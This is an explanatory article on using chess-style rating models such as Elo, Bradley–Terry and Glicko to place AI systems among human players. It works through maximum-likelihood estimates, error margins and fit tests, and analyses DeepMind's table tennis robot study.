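# Placing AI systems on human skill distributions with rating models

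## What a "human-level" claim says, and what a rating measures

A rating model is a statistical method for estimating a player's strength from their results against other players. Chess federations have used such models for more than sixty years to rank their members, and the same models can rate an AI system as another player. Researchers who do this want to know which people the system would usually beat and which people would usually beat it. The public often hears their answer only as "human-level", which leaves out most of that information.

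If a program plays 29 matches of some game against 29 different people and wins 13, or about 45%, its skill could be slightly below average or much higher, depending on whom it played. It might have beaten all 10 beginners it met, taken 3 matches from 10 club players and lost to all 9 strong tournament players. It might have played only club players. Or it might have played only masters, in which case it is stronger than nearly everyone who has ever learned the game. Arpad Elo, the physics professor for whom chess's Elo ratings are named, made the same point about tournaments in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), writing that a total score reflects only the opposition that the player happened to meet.

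The record needs a description of the opponents, which is most useful when researchers choose them deliberately. A stratum is a band of the human skill range from which researchers choose comparison players, as Google DeepMind did when it had a table tennis robot play people of very different levels.

### Which humans?

Even when the opponents are known, "human-level" can refer to very different claims. The weakest is that the system does better than the median adult. For many skills this is a low standard, since the median adult cannot read Finnish and plays chess badly or not at all. Doing better than the median person who practises the skill regularly is usually much harder. The median expert is a higher standard still, though how high depends on who counts as an expert. Chess has titles that define this, but most occupations have no equally clear definition. Some writers use "human-level"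 to mean that the system is better than the best person alive.

The claim that a system "beat a champion" describes a result that systems of widely different strengths could achieve. Estimating that range of strengths requires a model that connects strength to results.

### Ratings and expected scores

A rating is a number that estimates a player's strength from results. It has meaning only relative to other ratings on the same scale. Games among a group of players, called the rating pool, set that scale. The model uses ratings to predict a player's expected score, which is the average result when a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. In a game without draws, this is the chance of winning. When draws are possible, different mixes of results can give the same expected score. For example, 0.75 could mean three wins for every loss with no draws, or equal numbers of wins and draws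 with no losses.

For a player with rating R, the usual formula for the expected score E is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R)/400))

If the two ratings are equal, the exponent is 0, the denominator is 2, and E is 0.5. If the player is rated 200 points higher, the exponent is −0.5, the denominator is about 1.316, and E is about 0.76.

| Rating advantage | Expected score | Odds of winning, if there are no draws |
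| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |

Every further 400 points of rating difference multiplies the odds by ten. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in the American Statistical Association's magazine *Chance*, derives the whole formula from this rule.

The formula shows that a win over a champion can prove little. In a game without draws, a program rated 400 points below the champion wins any one game with probability 1/11, so it has a 61% chance of winning at least one game out of ten. For a program 200 points below, the chance is 94%. If either program won a game, its makers could truthfully announce that it had beaten the champion, even though the champion would still be clearly the better player.

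The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so adding 500 to every rating in the pool would not change any prediction. A rating of 0 therefore does not mean no skill, and a player rated 2000 is not twice as good as one rated 1000. Elo compared his scale to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, where the size of a gap is meaningful but the zero point is a convention. He put strong club players at 2000 because American chess players were used to that, and he left enough points below it that nobody's rating would turn negative.

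The gaps on that scale are easy to underestimate. Elo's table of categories puts novices below 1200 and contenders for the world championship above 2600. A player rated 1400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in every 3,160 games. Both play organised chess, and someone using the phrase loosely might call a program "human-level" if it matched either of them.

Because the zero is a convention, ratings from separate pools are not directly comparable. In April 2018 the American player Tatev Abrahamyan had a rating of 2366 from FIDE, the World Chess Federation, and 2473 from the United States Chess Federation, a difference of 107 points. A statement that a program "has a rating of 2400" is therefore incomplete without the rating pool, just as a statement that it won 13 of 29 is incomplete without the opponents.

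### Where the model came from

In 1928, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for measuring the strength of players in chess tournaments. The statistician Mark Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, describes the paper as an isolated effort far ahead of its time, and says little work followed in the field for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it now carries their names.

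In the Bradley–Terry model each player i has a positive strength π_i, and the probability that i beats j is π_i / (π_i + π_j). A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Setting π = 10^(R/400) gives the expected-score formula above, so the usual chess formula is the Bradley–Terry model on a 400-point scale.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many arguments that lead to the model. One of the simplest, which I. J. Good put forward in 1955, requires odds to multiply along a chain. If Ann beats Bob at odds of 2 to 1, and Bob beats Carol at 3 to 1, then Ann should beat Carol at 6 to 1. On the rating scale, those odds correspond to gaps of about 120, 191 and 311 points, so multiplying the odds means adding the gaps. Together with the assumption that a single number sums up each player's strength, this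 requirement implies the Bradley–Terry model. It also allows a program's results against club players to count as evidence about how it would do against masters it has never played. Whether real players' results meet this requirement has to be tested.

In 1959 the president of the United States Chess Federation put Elo in charge of a committee to revise its ratings. The systems then in use combined a player's percentage score with the average rating of the opponents. Elo thought this sensible but suspected that formulas without a derivation would rest on hidden assumptions that did not fit reality. He based his own system on the explicit assumption that a player's performances vary from day to day, following a normal curve around the player's average with a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of about 283 points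 (200 times the square root of 2), and someone who is 200 points better on average comes out ahead 76% of the time. After each event, players gain or lose points in proportion to how far their score was above or below expectation, which keeps the ratings current. The United States federation adopted the system in 1960 and FIDE in 1970.

Elo's normal curve and the Bradley–Terry formula give similar expected scores unless one side is far stronger, so for most purposes it hardly matters which one a federation uses. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger side's expected score is 92% in Elo's table and 91% under the formula. At 800 points, the weaker side's expected score is about 0.2% under the normal curve and 1% under the formula. Later tests on chess games found that weaker players do score more often than the normal curve predicts. The choice therefore matters when rating a program that is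 much stronger than its opponents.

The 400 in the formula is double the 200-point width of a "class" of players. According to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, the American federation had already adopted that width under an older system by Kenneth Harkness, and Elo kept it. On Elo's scale, an expected score of 75% takes a gap of 191 points, close to one class.

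### From a rating to a percentile

To place a program among people, a researcher first estimates its rating from its results, then finds where that rating falls within a group of people, which the researcher has to name.

Suppose the three programs that won 13 of 29 games all faced opponents rated in the same pool. For the program that met only club players, the odds against them were 13 to 16, and 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 13/16 is −36, so its rating is 1464 if each opponent is rated 1500. The same calculation gives 2264 for the program that met only masters, if each master is rated 2300. For the program that met a mixed field, suppose the beginners are rated 1000, the club players 1500 and the tournament players 2000. Under Elo's rule, its rating is the one at which the expected total score equals the actual total, which is about 1402. A player rated 1402 should score roughly 9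 out of 10 against the beginners, 3.6 out of 10 against the club players and 0.3 out of 9 against the tournament players, close to the program's actual scores of 10, 3 and 0. These ratings are rough, since 29 games leave a margin of more than 100 points on either side, but the difference between 1402 and 2264 is much larger than that.

A percentile is the share of a stated human group that the system outperforms, so the same rating can give very different percentiles in different groups. On FIDE's July 2015 list, a program rated 2500 on FIDE's scale would have stood above 93% of the 10,385 active players rated 2200 or more, and above 65% of the 2,193 rated 2400 or more. Among the 773 rated 2500 or more, many of them grandmasters, it would have been at the very bottom.

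The rating list is much less informative about the median adult, because most adults are not on it. We can guess that the program would beat nearly all of them, but only from general knowledge of how badly most people play.

Percentiles also don't show how far apart the top players are. On the same list, the 99th percentile of players rated 2200 or more was between 2600 and 2700, while Magnus Carlsen, the world champion, was rated 2853. A program at the 99th percentile of this already strong group would have had an expected score of at most 29% against him.

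### Percentiles in definitions of AGI

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work, have the same problem. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) reviews nine well-known definitions and related ideas. It notes that one popular definition, a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, leaves open "which people?". The paper defines a series of performance levels to address this. An Emerging system performs as well as or slightly better than an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th, and an Exceptional one the 99th (earlier versions called this level "Virtuoso"). A Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

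From Competent upwards, "skilled" means that the comparison group is a sample of adults who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. It can't qualify by beating a median adult who has never learned the skill. Morris and colleagues placed several existing definitions of AGI at Competent, but found that OpenAI's, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, fitted Exceptional better. People who use the term may therefore mean anything from the 50th percentile to the 99th.

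Their table of examples also distinguishes beating a champion from beating everyone. It places Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in a six-game match in 1997, at the 99th percentile, and the later chess engine Stockfish at Superhuman. Deep Blue's lower placement seems fair because it had lost to Kasparov the year before. The table also places AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at the 99th percentile, which is harder to defend because a later version beat the world's top-ranked player 3–0 in 2017. Morris and colleagues call the placements approximate and propose no benchmark that would settle them.

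A later framework from the same company, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a different comparison group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It would place a system on each of ten mental faculties by the share of that sample it outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead uses the "well-educated adult". The choice between these groups may matter little for broad faculties that everyone exercises, such as memory or attention, but it matters a great deal for a learned skill. A program rated 1464 on a chess scale would probably beat most of a representative sample but be unremarkable among regular players.

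Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They also warned that a practical sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. For example, a representative sample of a thousand adults will almost never include a chess grandmaster, so a program could beat everyone in it and still lose heavily to the top players on FIDE's list.

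## Fitting an AI system's results to a rating model

The three programs that each won 13 of 29 games got their ratings from Elo's rule, which sets a player's rating so that the expected total score equals the actual one. A short derivation from the Bradley–Terry model gives this rule, a margin of error for the rating, and a way to check whether a single number describes the program.

### The best estimate

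Suppose a program plays a game without draws against people rated 1400, 1600, 1800 and 2000, with 10 games at each rating. It wins 9, 7, 5 and 2 of these games, or 23 out of 40. If we assume for now that the people's ratings are exactly right, the only unknown is the program's rating, R.

For any guess at R, the expected-score formula gives the program's chance p of beating each opponent. Multiplying together a factor of p for every win and 1 − p for every loss gives the probability that the model assigns to the whole record. Statisticians call this product the likelihood of R. If the program plays n_k games in stratum k and wins s_k of them, the likelihood is

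L(R) = ∏ p_k^(s_k) × (1 − p_k)^(n_k − s_k)

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the rating at which L is largest, which is the rating that makes the actual record least surprising. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without moving the peak:

ln L(R) = Σ [s_k ln p_k + (n_k − s_k) ln(1 − p_k)]

When R rises, p rises at the rate (ln 10/400) × p(1 − p). After differentiation most of the terms cancel, which leaves

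d(ln L)/dR = (ln 10/400) × Σ (s_k − n_k p_k)

At the peak this slope is zero, so Σ s_k = Σ n_k p_k. The left side is the actual total score and the right side is the expected total, which is Elo's rule. Only one rating can satisfy it, because raising R always raises the expected total. (If the program wins or loses every game, no finite rating does.)

In the example, a rating of 1700 gives an expected total of 20.0 and a rating of 1800 gives 24.1. The actual total of 23 is about three-quarters of the way from the first to the second, and a finer search gives a rating of 1773. At that rating, the program's expected scores against the four strata are 8.95, 7.30, 4.61 and 2.13, which add up to 23.

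Hamilton and colleagues call the rule the "retrodictive criterion" and cite the argument that it would be strange to tell a team, based only on its results, that it should have won more games than it did. They also show that in the Bradley–Terry model, win totals contain all the information about strength in the results. So for a fixed set of opponents, the program's estimated strength depends only on its total number of wins. Beating someone rated 2000 and losing to someone rated 1400 counts the same as the reverse.

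### The margin of error

If the likelihood falls steeply on both sides of its peak, the results rule out most other ratings. If it falls slowly, they don't. The curvature at the peak measures this, and it gives the standard error (SE) of the estimate:

1/SE² = (ln 10/400)² × Σ p(1 − p)

The sum runs over all 40 games. For the program rated 1773, p(1 − p) is 0.094 for each game against opponents rated 1400, 0.197 against those rated 1600, 0.248 against those rated 1800 and 0.168 against those rated 2000. With ten games at each rating, the sum is 7.07. Multiplying by (ln 10/400)², which is 0.0000331, gives 0.000234, so the standard error is about 65 points and a 95% interval runs from about 1645 to 1901. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games, so reducing it to 20 points would take about 430 games.

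The standard error depends on the choice of opponents as well as the number of games. The quantity p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the two sides are equal. Forty games against opponents of exactly the program's strength would give a standard error of about 55, compared with about 90 for forty games against 1400-rated players alone, because the program would win about nine in ten of those whether its rating were 1750 or 1800. It would take 107 games against 1400-rated players to match the precision of 40 games against equals. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024), which estimates the rating gap between two programs by inverting the expected-score formula, warns that the method becomes very inaccurate when one side wins nearly every game.

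Because nobody knows an AI system's rating beforehand, it is safer to test it against some opponents it usually beats and some who usually beat it. This gives a slightly less precise estimate than using only equally rated opponents would (65 points instead of 55), but it protects against a bad first guess at the rating.

### Testing the fit

Bracketing also lets us test the model. Suppose a second program plays the same opponents and also scores 23, but does almost equally well against each of them.

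| Opponents' rating | Expected score at 1773 | First program | Second program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1400 | 8.95 | 9 | 6 |
| 1600 | 7.30 | 7 | 6 |
| 1800 | 4.61 | 5 | 6 |
| 2000 | 2.13 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 23 | 23 | 23 |

Both programs get a rating of 1773 with a standard error of 65, because both formulas use only the total. To check whether the rating describes each program's results, we square the gap between actual and expected score in each stratum, divide it by the variance n × p(1 − p), and add up the four results. If the model holds, this sum exceeds 7.8 only about one time in 20. The sum is 0.12 for the first program and 15.9 for the second. Chance alone would produce a sum as large as the second roughly one time in a thousand.

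The second program might be a strong player that crashes or blunders in some games regardless of its opponent. A rating of 1773 would be misleading, because the program loses four in ten games to people a 1773 player would nearly always beat, yet is competitive against people who would easily beat a 1773 player.

With ten games per stratum, the test detects only large departures from the model. A program that scored 8, 7, 5 and 3 would pass easily, with a sum of 1.5, though it might have a milder form of the same problem. The test also can't detect a weakness to one style of play, which can lead to circular results, if every stratum contains the same mix of styles.

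### Elo's updates and the K-factor

The Elo system, which chess federations use to keep many thousands of ratings current, adjusts the old rating after each event instead of fitting all the games again:

new R = R + K × (S − E)

Here S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and the K-factor sets how far one result can move the rating. A program rated 1500 has an expected score of 0.36 against someone rated 1600, so if K is 20 and the program wins, it gains 20 × (1 − 0.36) = 12.8 points.

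For a single game, the slope of the log-likelihood is (ln 10/400) × (S − E), so each Elo update moves the rating a small step in the direction that increases the likelihood. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that the update is exactly proportional to this slope only when the expected score comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, and approximately proportional with Elo's original normal curve.

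A larger K makes ratings settle faster but leaves them noisier. By Szczecinski's formulas, a rating with a K of 20 on the chess scale needs roughly 70 to 100 games to settle, and it still fluctuates around the player's true strength afterwards, with a standard deviation of about 42 points. At a K of 60, it settles about three times faster, but the standard deviation is about 72 points. When Szczecinski applied the analysis to six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams, the ratings of the vast majority of teams had not yet settled.

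Updating an Elo rating after each game is a poor way to rate a program after a short test. If the program in the example starts at 1500 and K is 20, its rating after the 40 games will on average be only about 1650, more than 120 points below the maximum-likelihood estimate. A K of 60 would bring it to about 1750, with much more noise. A program that doesn't change during the test has a fixed strength, so there is no reason to give later games more weight, and fitting all the results at once is better. When a company announces an Elo rating based on a few dozen games, the number may still depend on the starting value.

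The K that predicts best has to be found from data. Jeff Sonas, a longtime analyst of FIDE's rating data, argued on ChessBase in 2002 that 24 was the most accurate value for classical chess, which would have made ratings more than twice as responsive as under FIDE's practice at the time. The choice may matter little in other games. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) tested four schedules of K on 4.6 million online games of Ludo between about 321,000 people. Three lowered K as a player gained experience, as federations commonly do, and the fourth kept it at 30. The paper combined each schedule with three definitions of an experienced player. All twelve combinations scored between 0.548 and 0.554 on its measure of predictive success, where 1 is perfect.

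Those scores are low partly because the players were evenly matched. The model predicted the winner 52% of the time when the two players' ratings were within 30 points of each other, 66% when the gap was 100 to 200 points, and 75% when it was 200 to 500 points.

### Errors in the humans' own ratings

The program's standard error of 65 is correct only if the opponents' ratings are exact. If those ratings come from an Elo system with a K of 20, each is off by about 42 points even for a player whose strength never changes. If one person played all ten games in each stratum, errors of that size would raise the program's standard error to about 69. With 40 different opponents, the errors would mostly cancel and the standard error would stay below 66.

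Errors shared by all the opponents' ratings are more serious. If every rating in the pool is 50 points too low, the program's rating will also be 50 points too low, and more games will narrow its confidence interval without correcting the error.

Random errors in ratings also distort the scale. People near the top of a rating list are there partly because of good luck in recent games, and people near the bottom partly because of bad luck. So the true gap between someone rated 2000 and someone rated 1400 is, on average, smaller than 600 points, and the favourite wins less often than the formula predicts. In Szczecinski's simulations of 30 players with known strengths, the scale that best predicted results from Elo ratings was 13% wider than the true one when K was 20, and 45% wider when K was 60.

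Real ratings show the same flattening. In *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024*, Sonas (2024) told FIDE that players with a 200-point advantage were scoring 68%, when the formula predicts 76%. A score of 68% corresponds to a gap of 131 points. A higher-rated player with a K of 20 could expect to lose 15 or 20 rating points over ten such games. The flattening is much larger than in the simulation with a K of 20, so random error was probably not the only cause. FIDE responded by compressing its whole rating scale on 1 March 2024. According to FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), the aim was to make expected scores match its tables again.

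Maitra and colleagues also ran 184,000 simulated Ludo games between seven bots with fixed strategies. Based on the slopes they fitted, the 400 in the formula should have been about 500 for the human players and about 411 for the bots. The bots' strength never varied and each played a huge number of games, so their ratings had far less error and the standard formula was nearly right for them.

When a program plays people, the flattening makes its scores a little lower than predicted against weak opponents and a little higher against strong ones, like a milder version of the second program's results. A moderate misfit of this kind may come from the people's ratings rather than from the program. Szczecinski corrects for it by keeping the ratings but fitting the scale to actual results before making predictions. A researcher can do this with games between people in the same pool.

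Bracketing also limits the error from using the wrong scale. If the right scale in the example is 500 instead of 400, the program's estimate moves only from 1773 to about 1782, because overestimates and underestimates largely offset each other. If the program had instead played only 1400-rated people and won 36 of 40 games, its estimate would be 1782 on the 400-point scale and 1877 on the 500-point scale. No result in that test could resolve the 95-point difference.

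### Systems that keep track of uncertainty

Elo's system gives each player a rating but no measure of how reliable it is, whether the player has played five games or five thousand. Mark Glickman calls this the system's fundamental weakness in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*. His Glicko system, which he introduced in the 1990s, adds a rating deviation (RD), the standard error of the rating. New players usually start with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 350.

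The RD affects ratings in several ways. A player with a high RD moves further after each result, since the old rating was only a weak guess. Results against opponents with high RDs count for less, because the system shrinks the rating gap before computing the expected score. It multiplies the gap by 0.95 if the opponent's RD is 100, and by 0.67 if it is 350. After a set of games the player's own RD falls according to

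1/(new RD)² = 1/(old RD)² + 1/SE²

where SE is essentially the standard error from the formula above, with the discount for uncertain opponents. A new program that played the 40 games in the example would end with an RD of about 65, nearly all of it determined by the games.

The RD grows again when a player is inactive. The original rule replaces it each month with √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350, where the constant c controls how fast it grows. In Glickman's later *glicko boost* system, the growth also depends on the player's rating and current RD. Glicko-2 adds a third number, the volatility, which measures how erratically a player's strength changes. These adjustments are unnecessary for a frozen program, because its strength doesn't change, but they are needed for its human opponents. A researcher who recruits opponents from an online site that uses Glicko can use each player's RD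 to judge how far to trust their rating.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online gaming, also stores an average skill and an uncertainty for each player. It replaces the Bradley–Terry curve with a normal curve like Elo's original one. If β is the standard deviation of a player's performances, player i beats player j with probability

Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(2β² + σ_i² + σ_j²))

where μ is a player's average skill, σ is its uncertainty, and Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. What sets TrueSkill apart is that it handles teams. It treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances, and after a match it updates everyone's skill together. This makes it possible to rate a program that plays on a team with people, though the program's rating then depends on whether skill really adds up that way. A player who is excellent alone and useless to teammates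 breaks the assumption.

BayesElo, which the computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced in 2005, uses the Bradley–Terry curve and fits all the games together, as in the example, but adds a prior. A prior is an assumption, made before seeing any results, about which ratings are plausible. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) proves that with a normal-curve prior there is always a single best estimate, even for a player who has won every game, and that one new result can move the ratings only by a limited amount. The ratings are then somewhat biased towards the prior. If the prior is centred on 1500 with a standard deviation of 350, it lowers the program's rating in the example from 1773 to about 1764. The effect would be much stronger with only four games.

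In 2010, a joint fit of this general type won a public contest to predict real chess results better than Elo ratings. *How I won the "Chess Ratings - Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition* (2010) describes the method, Elo++, which moves a rating away from the average only when there is enough evidence for it. Its ratings bunched more closely around the mean than Elo's, but both systems mostly rated the same players as strong.

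### Draws and the first move

Most rating systems count a draw as half a win and half a loss. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, points out that a rating gap alone therefore doesn't determine how often two players will draw.

Szczecinski shows that using half points in Elo's update matches exactly one model of wins, draws and losses. In that model, a game behaves like two independent half-games, each worth half a point, and the stronger side wins each with probability p. Two equal players then draw half their games. If the program in the example played a game where draws followed this model and still scored 23, the standard error would fall from 65 to about 46, because scores with many draws vary less from game to game.

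In top-level correspondence chess, where players take days over a move and may consult chess engines, about 95% of games end in draws. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, examined 149,731 correspondence games in which the two players' ratings differed by exactly 50 points, and found that draws became steadily more common as the players' average rating rose. If draws count as half points, a program that drew 95% of its games against top-level correspondence players and won the rest would be rated only 17 points above them.

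Glickman's replacement gives each outcome a weight. For players with strengths θ_i and θ_j, the weights are exp(θ_i) for a win by i, exp(θ_j) for a win by j, and exp(β0 + (1 + β1)(θ_i + θ_j)/2) for a draw. Each outcome's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the three. When β1 is zero, evenly matched players draw at the same rate at every level, and when it is positive, stronger pairs draw more often. The full model also lets White's advantage grow with strength. The International Correspondence Chess Federation adopted the system in 2023.

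A program that always played White would gain a small advantage without playing any better, and the simplest remedy is to alternate colours. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) found that when two players on the chess site Lichess had equal ratings, White scored 51.5% in blitz games and 50.5% in slow ones, equivalent to advantages of about 10 and 3.5 rating points. Sonas's 2002 analysis of FIDE games put the advantage at 35 points.

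### How well the model predicts real games

In 2002 Sonas proposed replacing the Elo expected-score curve with a straight line, on which a player's expected score rises evenly to 100% at a rating advantage of about 400 points. *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems* (2022), which defends the straight line on other grounds, reports that Sonas found in 2011 that the line worked for games between highly rated players, but that the Elo curve seemed better when the data included all players. This favours the Elo curve for rating a program against a wide range of people.

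The broadest recent test is *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025), which uses results from eight sources. Seven are games: online chess, Go, Scrabble, StarCraft and Hearthstone, and professional tennis and Renju (a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row). The eighth is Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. For Hearthstone, a card game, the "players" are 27 types of deck.

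Tang and colleagues first tested whether the Bradley–Terry model held for their eight datasets, and rejected it on all of them. For most of the datasets, they fitted players' strengths to a random half of the games, then tested whether adding those strengths as extra predictors improved the model's fit to the other half. If the model were correct, any improvement would be due to chance, but the improvement was larger than chance could explain. For Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena, they found no violation with this test, but they did with a second version that looked for circular patterns.

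With 11.6 million chess games, though, even a tiny departure from the model is detectable, so the rejections don't show that its predictions are bad. To measure how good they are, Tang and colleagues compared Elo with Glicko, TrueSkill, Elo2k and Pairwise. They ran each system through each dataset in order, predicting every game before learning its result. Elo2k gives each player several numbers instead of one, so it can represent A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Pairwise uses only the two players' past record against each other. They scored the predictions by log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily. Lower is better, and giving each player a 50% chance in every game scores 0.693.

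| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.569 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.610 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.638 | 0.632 | 0.637 | not run |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.635 | 0.631 | 0.639 | not run |
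| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

In seven of the eight datasets, the best system gave each player a single rating, though the systems performed almost equally in Chatbot Arena. Plain Elo was never more than about 0.012 behind the best rival. Elo2k beat plain Elo in Go and, narrowly, in chess, but TrueSkill beat them both in both games.

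Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss into two parts. The first is the error that remains even with the best possible parameters, because the model is wrong. The second, the regret, is the extra error from having to learn those parameters from the data. A flexible model has less of the first and more of the second. When each player has only a few dozen games, the regret dominates and the simple model has the lower total loss.

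Their simulations confirmed this, and so did real data with more games per player. Elo2k predicted better than Elo for 480 Go players with at least 5,000 games each, and for the Hearthstone decks. Chatbot Arena was an exception. The best Elo2k model fitted it hardly better than the best one-number model, so more data couldn't help. A test of one AI system against people almost always has few games per person, and a single rating does well under those conditions.

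A rating model can predict results well on average and still rank players in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues built an example with five players, numbered from best to worst, in which each player does at least as well against every opponent as any lower-placed player. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but the two never meet. Player 3 plays only player 5 and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 nearly always loses to player 1 and beats player 4 in 70% of games, and player 4 is about even with player 5. Ratings fitted to these games therefore put player 3 above player 2.

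With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry fit rates player 3 about 640 points above player 2 on the chess scale, although player 2 is stronger. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the error margins of the two ratings were far from overlapping, so the standard check on precision would not have revealed the error. Player 3's rating came entirely from its lopsided record against one weak opponent, and the model had to extrapolate from that record to games against stronger ones. The rating of a program tested only against beginners would be unreliable for the same reason.

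## Choosing the comparison humans

The earlier examples gave three imaginary programs a record of 13 wins in 29 games, which is the record of a real robot. Google DeepMind mounted an industrial arm on two motorised rails at the end of a table tennis table, and it played one match against each of 29 people. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) could use this record to describe the robot's skill because they had graded the people before any of them met the robot.

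The researchers recruited adult volunteers from the local area, including a table tennis club, and excluded members of their own team. Each of the 59 volunteers played against a professional coach, Barney Reed, who graded them as beginner, intermediate, advanced or advanced+. The volunteers also filled in a questionnaire about their experience, which Reed did not see before grading them. Beginners had typically played for less than a year, and less than once a month. Intermediate players had typically played for more than a year, at least weekly, with little or no coaching. Everyone in the top two levels had played for more than three years and received coaching, and the advanced+ players had entered the most tournaments. The questionnaire answers fitted the grades, which matters because Reed is one of the paper's authors and may have known some of the club's players.

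The researchers then invited 29 of the volunteers back. Almost all first practised with Reed to get used to the paddle, which carried lights for motion tracking. Each played three games to 11 points against the robot, with Reed as referee. They played the third game even if one side had already won the first two, so that every match produced a similar amount of data. The robot adapted its choice of shots during a match, but the researchers reset it for each new opponent.

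The robot could not serve, so the human always served, and a rally counted only once the robot had returned the ball. Some of the stronger players repeatedly attempted risky serves, since they did not lose a point for a failed serve.

| Level | People | Matches the robot won | Points the robot won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 7 | 7 (100%) | 72% |
| Intermediate | 11 | 6 (55%) | 50% |
| Advanced and advanced+ | 11 | 0 | 34% |
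| All | 29 | 13 (45%) | 49% |

The group sizes in this table are those that best fit the reported percentages. D'Ambrosio and colleagues concluded that the robot plays at an intermediate level because it beat everyone below that level, about half the people at it, and nobody above it.

### How sure is the 55%?

Six wins in 11 matches give a 95% interval of 23% to 83% for the robot's true chance of beating a randomly chosen intermediate player. At 23%, it would win six or more of 11 matches about one time in 40, and at 83% it would win six or fewer about equally rarely. On the 400-point scale, the interval runs from about 200 points below a typical intermediate player to about 280 points above. Estimating the robot's chance to within 10 percentage points would take nearly 100 matches against intermediate players.

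The other groups are small too. Seven wins out of seven against beginners are compatible with a win probability as low as 65%, and 11 straight losses to players from the top two levels with one as high as 24%. Still, the gap between these results is far too large to be luck, so the ranking of the levels is reliable.

The share of points is more informative than the match record. Games in a smaller follow-up study lasted 18 points on average, so 11 matches of three games would contain about 600 points. Playing to 11 also magnifies a small edge. If the robot won each point independently with probability 34%, it would win about 6% of games and about 1% of best-of-three matches. A robot that wins a third of the points will therefore usually lose all 11 matches, as will one that wins a tenth, so only the share of points distinguishes them. But the 600 points came from only 11 intermediate players,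 and if those players happened to be weak for their level, all the points would be biased in the robot's favor.

The robot also won every first game against beginners and intermediate players. If each person had played just one game, it would have beaten all 18 and might have looked like an advanced player. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suggest that people were still getting used to a loud, unfamiliar opponent and a strange paddle. In the second game, the better players began to exploit its weaknesses, above all its trouble with underspin. People who mentioned underspin in their comments on the second and third games were significantly more likely to have won their match. The robot did better again in the third game, perhaps because it had adapted to its opponents.

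The follow-up study had five players and different rules. The serve changed sides every two points, and the human's serves could win or lose points as usual. The robot won one of five matches and 43% of the points. According to the paper, its returns of serve were at about beginner level. In their online summary, D'Ambrosio and colleagues claim intermediate play only "on rallies".

The study's main omission is a rating for each player. "Intermediate" is one coach's category, and nobody knows how many rating points separate it from "advanced" or whether another coach would draw the line in the same place. This makes it hard to compare the robot with later ones such as Sony's Ace. Recruiting some players with official ratings would have helped, as would having the volunteers play one another.

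### Volunteers

Researchers use human opponents both to estimate a system's rating and to calculate what share of people it outperforms, and these uses call for different samples. Estimating a rating requires opponents who have accurate ratings and are not much weaker or stronger than the system. The maximum-likelihood formula uses each opponent's rating but not how common such players are, so masters can be heavily overrepresented without harming the estimate. A percentile, however, depends entirely on how skill is distributed in the group it refers to.

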